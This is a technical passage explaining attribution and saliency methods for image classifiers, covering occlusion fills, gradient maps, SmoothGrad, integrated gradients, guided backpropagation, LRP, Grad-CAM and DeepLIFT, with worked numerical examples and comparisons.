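Suppose a network recognises dogs only by the snout. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with a snout and 0.1 without. If the snout is hidden, the ears and body are still visible, so the generator draws a snout 95% of the time. The average output is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the map shows a drop of only 0.04 for the one feature the network uses. Patches from random photographs would almost never contain a snout in the right place, so they would give a drop of about 0.8.

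Both numbers are correct, but the conditional drop measures what the snout adds to the information in the rest of the picture, while the marginal drop measures how the network responds when the snout is gone. The marginal drop is the one to use for finding the regions that drive a decision, though it is also more open to the objection about unnatural images. Prediction difference analysis uses conditional replacement, so a small value in its maps may mean either that the network ignores the region or that the region is easy to guess from its surroundings.

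### Generated fills

Lindl and colleagues observed this reconstruction when they replaced LIME's flat colours with the output of LaMa, a fast inpainting network. In one photograph, the hidden region covered three rose hips but left thin slivers of their edges visible, and LaMa redrew the fruit from these slivers. Widening the hidden region by a few pixels made LaMa draw background instead. In similar examples, a margin of 8 pixels removed the object and sharply lowered the classifier's confidence. A margin only hides leftover edges, so a generator can still reconstruct a hidden snout from a visible pair of ears.

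Inpainting networks do not always produce realistic fills either. Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 altered images with 10,000 real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. Lower values mean greater similarity. The inpainting network LaMa scored 6.7, but the older DeepFill scored 56.5, worse than flat colours at 30.5. A fill that redraws the object can also score as well as one that shows a good background, because both look real.

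*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that generated content keeps the altered pictures within the distribution of natural images. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) had doubted this in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, because a picture that looks plausible to people may still differ from the training data. They also questioned whether replacing a feature with an invented one counts as removing it.

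Some recent methods control what the generator draws. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* gives Stable Diffusion, an image generator, a list of things that should and should not appear in the gap, chosen to make the correct answer false. This keeps the generator from redrawing what was hidden, but the new content may count against the original answer, so the drop in score no longer measures only the loss of the hidden content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the same generator to make the image show the classifier's second choice. It replaces at most half of the image, because with larger gaps the generator often just adds another object.

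The generator's biases can therefore affect the result. To check for this, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) used two different types of generator to remove objects from scenes, and compared how people and 19 vision-language models described the results of each. The gap between people and models remained with the second generator. The same check would work for an occlusion map, because a region that matters under two unrelated fills is a safer finding than one that matters under only one.

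Computing time limits such checks. LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered images for one explanation. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because diffusion models, which produce better pictures, would have taken much longer.

### How reliable is a fill?

Blücher and colleagues proposed measuring a fill's reliability with the network itself. They hide randomly chosen superpixels, record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, and average it over random orders and over all amounts of hiding:

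R = average of p(original class | image with a random set of superpixels hidden)

The reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score tracks the network's probability for the original class after part of the picture is hidden. A high score means that the network can still use the visible parts. The highest probability for any class would be misleading, since a ResNet that labels a masked flatworm "crossword puzzle" may be very confident.

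The researchers compared five fills: the dataset's average colour, a colour sampled from the image, patches from training images, classical inpainting and diffusion. Diffusion consistently scored highest on both versions of ResNet-50 that they tested. The choice of fill affected the score most, followed by the number of superpixels and the choice of network. The shape of the superpixels had the least effect.

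Fills with flat colours or training patches were more reliable with a few large superpixels, while inpainting was more reliable with many small ones, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. Superpixels that followed object outlines raised the scores of the simple fills, probably because the outlines revealed what was missing, but lowered those of the inpainting fills. Large patches are therefore a better choice for a grey fill, and there is little reason to use an elaborate segmentation with diffusion.

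A fill can get a high R-OMS score without removing the evidence it was meant to hide. Leaving the image unchanged would get the best possible score, and a generator that redraws the dog's snout benefits in the same way. The best evidence that diffusion's score doesn't come only from such reconstruction is from a ViT. Its scores and its internal activity for the visible patches were similar whether the hidden patches were filled by diffusion or their tokens were dropped. Dropping tokens adds no content, so this agreement suggests that diffusion fills disturb the network little and add little useful information on average, though a fill could still reconstruct the hidden content in a particular picture.

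One of the two ResNet-50s had standard training, while the other was trained with a modern procedure that used heavy augmentation, so many of its training images were artificially altered. Grey patches misled the standard network, but the other still confidently predicted the correct class when grey covered much of the image, because it had learned to ignore flat, uninformative areas.

Whether a grey square disturbs a network depends on how that network was trained, which is a strong reply to the objection about unnatural images. People cannot judge the effect by looking at the altered image, and Blücher and colleagues conclude that human judgement of occluded images is inherently flawed. A map made with a plain grey fill may be reliable for one network and misleading for another with the same architecture, so anyone making occlusion maps should measure the fill's effect on the network in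 question. Training a network on occluded images can also make it tolerate the fill, but the map then describes the retrained network.

### Correcting the output

Two other approaches keep the simple fill and adjust the network's output instead. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate detector to give each altered image an inlier score s between 0 and 1. The original image scores 1, a completely grey one scores 0, and other images fall in between according to how closely their features match those of the best-matching class. The corrected drop is

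D⁺(w) = p(c | x) − s(w) · p(c | x with w hidden)

The correction assumes that networks are too confident about unnatural images, so it lowers the probability for those images. This can increase the measured drop but never reduce it. If covering empty sky with a square leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.9, but the occluded image has an inlier score of 0.8, the corrected drop is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18, even though the network's probability didn't change. The correction therefore doesn't answer the objection that occlusion maps count the network's reaction to the fill as lost evidence, and it can make that error worse.

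Qiu and colleagues compared corrected and ordinary maps from a 50-pixel sliding patch, using two networks on each of two datasets. On the pixel-removal test that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE, the corrected maps did better in one of the four network-dataset combinations and worse in the other three. They did better in all four on a modified test, but that test uses the same inlier score as the corrected maps. The 39 participants in a user study clearly preferred the corrected maps, which suggests that the maps are plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the network.

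Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias towards particular classes. They replace the network's logits z for an altered image with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. They fit both so that the corrected prediction for an altered image matches the network's prediction for the unaltered one. If blacked-out scans bias the network towards "healthy", the correction counteracts this. In medical tests on images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, with far less computation. Fills based on average pixel values gave inconsistent results.

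The image tests used a ViT, so they don't show how well the correction works for CNNs. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that a correction with so many fitted numbers can fail on new images. The resulting map also explains the corrected network rather than the original.

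## How gradients are turned into maps

Unlike an occlusion map, a gradient map takes only one backward pass and needs no fill value. But it shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel rather than how much each pixel contributes to the score, and in deep networks the gradient changes erratically from one pixel to the next. Most gradient-based methods developed since 2013 try to fix one of these two problems.

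### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, in which each pixel's weight shows how strongly it affects the score. A CNN is not linear, but close to a particular photograph x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

The slopes wᵢ make up the map. Computing them takes four steps:

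1. Run the network on the photograph and store the values in every layer.
2. Put a 1 at the logit of the chosen class and a 0 at the other logits, and pass this signal back layer by layer.
3. At a convolution, multiply the signal by the layer's weights. At a ReLU, let the signal through only where the ReLU's input was positive. At a max-pooling layer, send the signal to the position that held the largest value in its block and nothing to the others.
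4. At the image, each pixel now has three slopes, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest absolute value of the three.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign of the slope. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that this gave clearer maps for ImageNet. They suggest this is because a network has to recognise a ball of any colour, so the slope is negative on a dark ball against a bright background and positive on a white ball against a dark one. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such steep slopes that the rest of the map could otherwise look black.

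The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had used location labels in training. However, their procedure needed a separate colour segmentation step to recover whole objects, because a gradient map may mark only an object's most distinctive part.

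### Saturation and thresholds

Slopes can misrepresent contributions in two ways. One is saturation, for which Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at x = 2 is zero. A gradient map would leave x blank there, even though x is responsible for the whole output. In a photograph, this can make less relevant pixels stand out more than relevant ones.

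Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value gives a map called gradient × input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives the pixel's exact contribution if the model is linear and the baseline is zero. The resulting map is signed and usually looks sharper than a plain gradient map, though Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge in the photograph can create an edge in the product even if the gradients have none. The multiplication doesn't help with saturation, because a gradient of zero times any pixel value is still zero.

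It also makes the other problem, a jump at a threshold, easy to see. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that y = ReLU(x − 10):

| Input x | Output y | Slope | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

As x passes 10, the output barely changes, but the attribution jumps from 0 to about 10. The attributions still add up to the output if the bias receives −10, but a map has no pixel for the bias. A deep CNN contains many ReLUs with such thresholds, so two nearly identical photographs can produce noticeably different maps.

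### Why gradient maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps of deep CNNs typically look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues moved one image a very short distance in a random direction. The start and end images looked identical to people, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, where the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. Researchers call this the shattered gradient problem. In the worst case, the number of jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with the depth of a ReLU network.

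A small ripple in the class score can cause large swings in its slope. For example, the ripple in f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never moves the output by more than 0.01, but the slope swings between −9 and 11 around its average of 1. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variations in the network's output, while averaging over perturbed inputs suppresses them. This helps explain why Ancona and colleagues found more pixel-to-pixel variation in gradient-based maps than in occlusion maps, which measure the effect of larger changes to the input.

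The ripples may come partly from how CNNs shrink their grids. In a two-by-two block, max-pooling passes the whole signal back to the position with the largest value and nothing to the other three, and a slight change in the image can make a different position the largest. According to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), a method called FORGrad is based on the view that the noise comes mainly from max-pooling and from striding, in which a convolution filter skips positions. FORGrad removes the fine-grained part of the gradient with a filter whose strength is fixed for each architecture and attribution method. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also considers pooling the likely reason that gradient methods do poorly on CNNs, and adds FORGrad to the gradient methods it compares.

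Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) suggest instead, in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, that CNNs don't filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output, so the gradient remains nonzero where those features are. To test whether a gradient map can highlight useless pixels, they replaced the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with random noise. The corner could not help predict the label, and the trained network was about as accurate as usual, but its gradient maps were still nonzero there.

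Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. The experiment supports this if a reader takes the map as showing what helped the network decide. But the slopes are correct, and a network can respond slightly to a random corner even though doing so is useless. The noise could therefore accurately show that the network is sensitive to many irrelevant pixels. Kim and colleagues also caution that not all noise necessarily corresponds to irrelevant features, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the network or a limitation of the method.

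### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method introduced by Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient, and averages the results over n noisy copies:

R = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

In the ripple example, averaging the slope over a short stretch gives a value close to 1. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses much the same settings. The averaging also works with other gradient-based methods, and training the network on noisy images makes the maps even cleaner.

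Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. In 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad highlighted the object more consistently than the plain gradient did, especially against a uniform background, which is evidence that its maps are plausible. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed network. Neither version is complete in general, and if the network's output is flat throughout the sampled neighbourhood, the average slope is zero.

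Adding noise also has side effects. It can push a white pixel beyond the brightest valid value, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps, measured at up to 12.6%, to such samples. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather forecasting networks, finds that noise in a CNN's input shifts the attribution map sideways, so averaging the maps pixel by pixel blurs features that are sharp in each one. The noise level can also change the result. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients can give contradictory results when its settings change.

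### Integrated gradients

SmoothGrad averages slopes around the image. Integrated gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages them along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

With a black baseline, the points along the line are dimmed copies of the photograph. In practice, a program computes the gradients for a series of these copies, averages them for each pixel, and multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values.

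Integrated gradients fixes both earlier examples. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. For the ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input of 11, the slope is 1 on only the last eleventh of the line, so the attribution is 11 × 1/11 = 1. Integrated gradients is complete because adding up the slopes along a path always gives the total change in the output.

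The sum is exact only with infinitely many steps, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5% of the exact value. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which traces visual concepts back to pixels, still uses the method in this form, with a black baseline and 50 to 300 steps.

### How the baseline shapes the map

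The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a black ball on a white background. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns all the attribution to the background, even if the network recognises the ball by its dark colour. With a white baseline, the ball gets all the attribution, and both maps are complete. Gradient × input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, so it also assigns nothing to black pixels when black is encoded as 0. However, many networks subtract the average training image from their inputs. Zero then represents the average colour, and pixels of that colour get no attribution instead.

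The baseline can also reverse the sign of an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones at the edges, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries. But suppose the network treats darkness as a sign of disease, so that its score falls by 1 for each unit of brightness, and that a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and healthy tissue 0.5. The lesion pixel's attribution is then −1 × (0.2 − 0) = −0.2 with a black baseline, but −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.3 with healthy tissue as the baseline. The negative attributions inside the lesions could therefore mean that the network did use their dark colour as evidence of disease.

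Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. If that picture were the baseline, the map might show traces of the alterations. A black image and an image of pure noise both qualify, but the researchers prefer black, partly for the visual reason that it may give cleaner edges.

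*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) objects that a black baseline can be so unlike a natural image that it introduces artefacts or misses relevant features. It also objects that a single path can collect noise from the gradients and produce speckled maps. Its method therefore samples several baselines and gives different weights to the points along the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path by breaking the image into components and adding the large-scale structure before the fine detail, rather than brightening the whole image evenly. The resulting maps are less noisy and take hardly any more computation.

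Every smooth path from the baseline to the image gives a complete map, so completeness is not a reason to prefer one path over another. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by its symmetry, meaning that two inputs that play the same role and have the same values receive the same credit. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that the method was unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions under which it is the only method within a class. These results establish mathematical properties of the method, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

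### Guided backpropagation

Other methods use a single backward pass but change what happens at each layer. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see what the higher layers of a CNN without pooling had learned. Zeiler and Fergus's earlier technique, deconvolution, relied on the positions of the maxima in pooling layers and gave blurry results without them. Springenberg and colleagues combined its rule for ReLUs with that of the plain gradient. Their method, guided backpropagation, passes a signal back through a ReLU only if both the ReLU's input and the signal itself are positive. For three ReLUs, the rules work as follows:

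| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from above | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain gradient passes back | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Deconvolution passes back | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation passes back | 0 | 0 | 1 |

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), guided backpropagation highlights a pixel only if a path connects it to the output with every ReLU active and every slope positive. The map therefore leaves out evidence against the class. It also leaves out some evidence for the class, because two negative slopes in a row multiply to a positive effect, but guided backpropagation stops the signal after the first.

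Guided backpropagation produces very sharp maps, often with crisp outlines of eyes and fur, but Springenberg and colleagues note that these maps are not true gradients. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "boxer" and "tiger cat" maps were nearly identical. A map that hardly changes with the class can't explain why the network chose one class over another. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that randomizing the weights in the later layers also leaves the maps unchanged.

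Kim and colleagues' method, RectGrad, is a stricter version of the same idea. It multiplies each unit's activity by the signal arriving there and passes on only the signals with the highest products in each layer. In their main comparison, only the top 2% passed, and the background became almost blank, as one would expect from such a strict cutoff.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back shares of the score instead of slopes. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the class score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If zⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j times the activity of unit i, the ε-rule gives unit i the relevance

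rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · rⱼ, where zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j plus its bias

The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1. Without a bias, and ignoring ε, it passes back 6 and 2. With a bias of −2, the total falls to 2, so it passes back 12 and 4, and the bias absorbs −8. The pixel values therefore add up to the class score minus whatever the biases and ε absorb.

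In networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, so it shares its problems with noise and thresholds. It can fail with other nonlinearities, and Ancona and colleagues found that it gave no meaningful maps with the sigmoid function. ε-LRP depends on the ratio of a nonlinearity's output to its input. Because the sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, this ratio is about 50 for an input of 0.01 and grows as the input gets closer to 0.

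Current practice often applies different rules to different layers. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and Samek and colleagues recommend it for the lower convolutional layers, where it smooths the map without the repeated passes that SmoothGrad needs. The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows that plain gradients and the αβ-rule both follow from a game in which two players choose routes from the output back to the input. Changing the players' strategies produces new rules, such as ones that avoid units sensitive to input noise. On a vision transformer, one of these rules placed attribution on the target object better than all the methods it was compared with, though better placement doesn't show that its maps were more faithful.

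### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and so avoids the noise that builds up on the way to the pixels. This layer still records where things are in the image, and its filters respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. If Aᵏ is the grid of values from filter k, with Z positions, the method computes

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ_p ∂S/∂Aᵏ_p, summed over all positions p

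L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ )

The weight αₖ is the average slope of the logit with respect to the cells in filter k's grid. The map L is the sum of the grids, each multiplied by its weight, with negative values set to zero. For VGG-16, the map has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and software enlarges the map to fit the photograph.

In the picture with the dog and the cat, Grad-CAM highlighted only the chosen animal, and the maps looked very similar to occlusion maps. It also located objects better, with an error rate of 56.5% for VGG-16's top prediction, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. As a result, a Grad-CAM map can't show evidence against a class. Averaging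 the slopes also gives each filter a single weight for the whole image, so if a filter's activity matters in one place but not in another, Grad-CAM may highlight both.

A 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map can show that the network responded to the cat, but not whether it used the stripes or the ears. Guided Grad-CAM therefore enlarges this map and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map, which brings out the cat's stripes. However, the guided backpropagation map hardly depends on the class, so the added detail is weak evidence that the network used the stripes to predict "tiger cat".

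*Fusion-CAM* (2026) finds that noise and saturation affect Grad-CAM too, causing false highlights in the background and gaps on the object. It sets the lowest values in the Grad-CAM map to zero before combining it with a map from a different method. This cleans up the background whether or not the network used it.

### Passes, signs and resolution

The table gives the usual form of each method.

| Method | Passes per map | Signed? | Complete? | Resolution |
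|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | No, absolute values | No | Pixels |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Drops negative signals at ReLUs | No | Pixels |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases | Pixels |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | Optional | No | Pixels |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Yes | Yes, with enough steps | Pixels |
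| ε-LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Except for biases and ε | Pixels |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | No, positive only | No | Last convolutional grid |

Samek and colleagues timed three methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, LRP produced 204 maps per second, integrated gradients with 25 network evaluations per map produced 5.8, and occlusion with a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16 produced 2.4. On ResNet-50, LRP produced 189, integrated gradients 8.7 and occlusion 4.0. Occlusion took only about twice as long as integrated gradients at this coarse setting, but a smaller stride would widen the gap.

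## How DeepLIFT works

DeepLIFT's main purpose is to credit regions that supply evidence even though the gradient there is zero. Hiding regions one at a time can also miss such evidence.

### Evidence that gradients and occlusion both miss

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that has two inputs, i₁ and i₂:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

Suppose that y is the score for the class "bicycle" and that each input represents one wheel, with a value of 1 if the wheel is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

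| i₁ | i₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With both wheels visible, the ReLU's input is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is zero for both inputs. Hiding either wheel alone leaves y at 1, so an occlusion map made with a patch too small to cover both wheels is also blank. Hiding both wheels lowers y by 1, but both maps assign zero to each input.

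### Differences and multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network on the image and on the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference input. Each unit's difference-from-reference is Δt = t − t⁰, where t is its activity on the image and t⁰, its reference value, is its activity on the baseline.

The method divides Δt among the units x₁, …, xₙ that feed into t, so that their contributions C add up to it:

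C(Δx₁, Δt) + … + C(Δxₙ, Δt) = Δt

This is completeness, applied to every unit in the network and not just to the final output. Dividing a contribution by the difference that caused it gives a multiplier:

m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a slope, but it describes the whole change from the baseline to the image, where a slope describes an infinitely small one. Multipliers also combine across layers in the same way as slopes. If the inputs xᵢ affect an output z through a layer of units yⱼ, then

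m(Δxᵢ, Δz) = Σⱼ m(Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ) · m(Δyⱼ, Δz)

This chain rule lets DeepLIFT work backward from the output one layer at a time, as ordinary backpropagation does. When it reaches the image, it multiplies each pixel's multiplier by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers convolutions and fully connected layers. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the bias b is the same for the image and the baseline, so it cancels:

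Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ

Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. DeepLIFT therefore never assigns part of the output to a bias, whereas gradient × input and ε-LRP can.

The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input, such as the ReLU. That input must receive the whole change in the output, so

m(Δx, Δy) = Δy / Δx

When Δx is close to zero, the ordinary slope replaces this ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

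In the bicycle network, the input to the ReLU is z = 1 − i₁ − i₂, the baseline is (0, 0), and the image is (1, 1).

1. Between the baseline and the image, z goes from 1 to −1, h from 1 to 0 and y from 0 to 1. The differences are Δz = −2, Δh = −1 and Δy = 1.
2. The Linear rule gives a multiplier of −1 from each input to z, and −1 from h to y.
3. The Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of Δh/Δz = 0.5, although its slope at the image is zero.
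4. By the chain rule, each input has a multiplier of (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input changed by 1, so each gets 0.5.

The rule also removes the jump that gradient × input shows for y = ReLU(x − 10). With a baseline of 0, the contribution of x is y, so it rises continuously from 0 as x passes 10.

Both examples depend on a bias. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network without biases, with an all-zero baseline, the Rescale rule produces the same map as gradient × input. Most CNNs have biases, so the two maps usually differ.

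### Two inputs that are both necessary

The Rescale rule can still give all the credit to one of two necessary inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with the smaller of two numbers, which a network can compute with a single ReLU:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

A class score that is high only when two parts of an object are both present would behave similarly. With i₁ = 5, i₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 3. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The first input then contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second contributes 3, which is the whole output, although setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero.

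RevealCancel, the third rule, avoids this by treating positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. Let x⁰ be the reference value of the unit's input, and Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ the sums of the positive and negative contributions to its change. For y = f(x), the rule defines

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

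Each line averages two effects: that of adding one part before the other, and that of adding it after. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part.

In the example, the ReLU receives +5 from i₁ and −3 from i₂. Adding the +5 first raises the output by 5, and adding it second raises it by only 2, so the average is 3.5. Adding the −3 first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output by 3, so the average is −1.5. The ReLU's output is subtracted from i₁, so i₁ gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i₂ gets −(−1.5) = 1.5.

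| Method | i₁ = 5 | i₂ = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Occlusion also marks both inputs here, although its values add up to twice the output. It misses redundant evidence, as with the two wheels, but detects inputs that are both needed.

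Shrikumar and colleagues point out that RevealCancel can amplify noise. Suppose a ReLU activates only when its input exceeds 4, and its input receives contributions of +6 and −5 relative to a reference value of 0. The total is 1, so the ReLU stays inactive and the Rescale rule passes back nothing. RevealCancel passes back +1 and −1, because the positive part would have activated the ReLU on its own. If the inputs to an inactive filter are only noise, these contributions are noise too.

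### The link to Shapley values

Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values, where adding an input means changing it from its baseline value to its actual value. The RevealCancel rule computes the exact Shapley values of the positive and negative parts at each unit, which requires considering only the two orders in which those parts can be added.

RevealCancel only approximates Shapley values because it divides the credit within each part in proportion to size. For y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1. Neither input alone activates the ReLU, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Both inputs are positive, so Rescale and RevealCancel give the same result, 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

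A related method, DeepSHAP, averages DeepLIFT's contributions over many baselines, such as a sample of training images. The documentation for SHAP, a software library for computing Shapley values, recommends 100 baselines for a good estimate and 1,000 for a very good one. The averaged contributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output for the baselines. More baselines make that average more precise but don't remove the approximation inside each DeepLIFT pass.

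### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines the reference value of every unit, and Shrikumar and colleagues consider the choice critical. They advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For white digits on a black background, they use an all-black image. For DNA, they use the average frequency of each letter, or shuffle the sequence several times and average the results.

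Photographs have no such obvious background. In the notes to their code, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the developers recommend a baseline that keeps the properties users don't care about and scrambles the ones of interest. They also advise users to check that the network's output for the baseline is what they expect. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline produced maps in which the outlines of objects stood out, while a black baseline gave more confusing maps. The developers suggest that the network may also have been responding to colour, which a black baseline would bring out.

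The clear outlines are weak evidence that the blurred baseline is better. Blurring changes an image most at its edges and hardly at all in flat areas, and DeepLIFT multiplies by that change. The outlines would therefore tend to stand out even if the network relied mainly on colour. DeepLIFT's developers call the best choice of baseline an open problem.

### Why DeepLIFT explains logits

Completeness causes a problem when the output is a probability, because a probability can't exceed 1. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside et al., 2016), which describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT, gives an example in which two inputs add up to a logit and a sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability. With both inputs at 0, the probability is 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. If x₂ is also 100, the probability is still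 about 1, so the inputs split the increase of 0.5 and x₁ gets only 0.25. DeepLIFT therefore normally explains the logit, to which x₁ contributes 100 in both cases.

Logits have a drawback of their own when there are several classes. A region that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, but it looks like evidence for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a region's average contribution over all n classes:

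C′(Δx, Δc) = C(Δx, Δc) − (1/n) · Σₖ C(Δx, Δcₖ)

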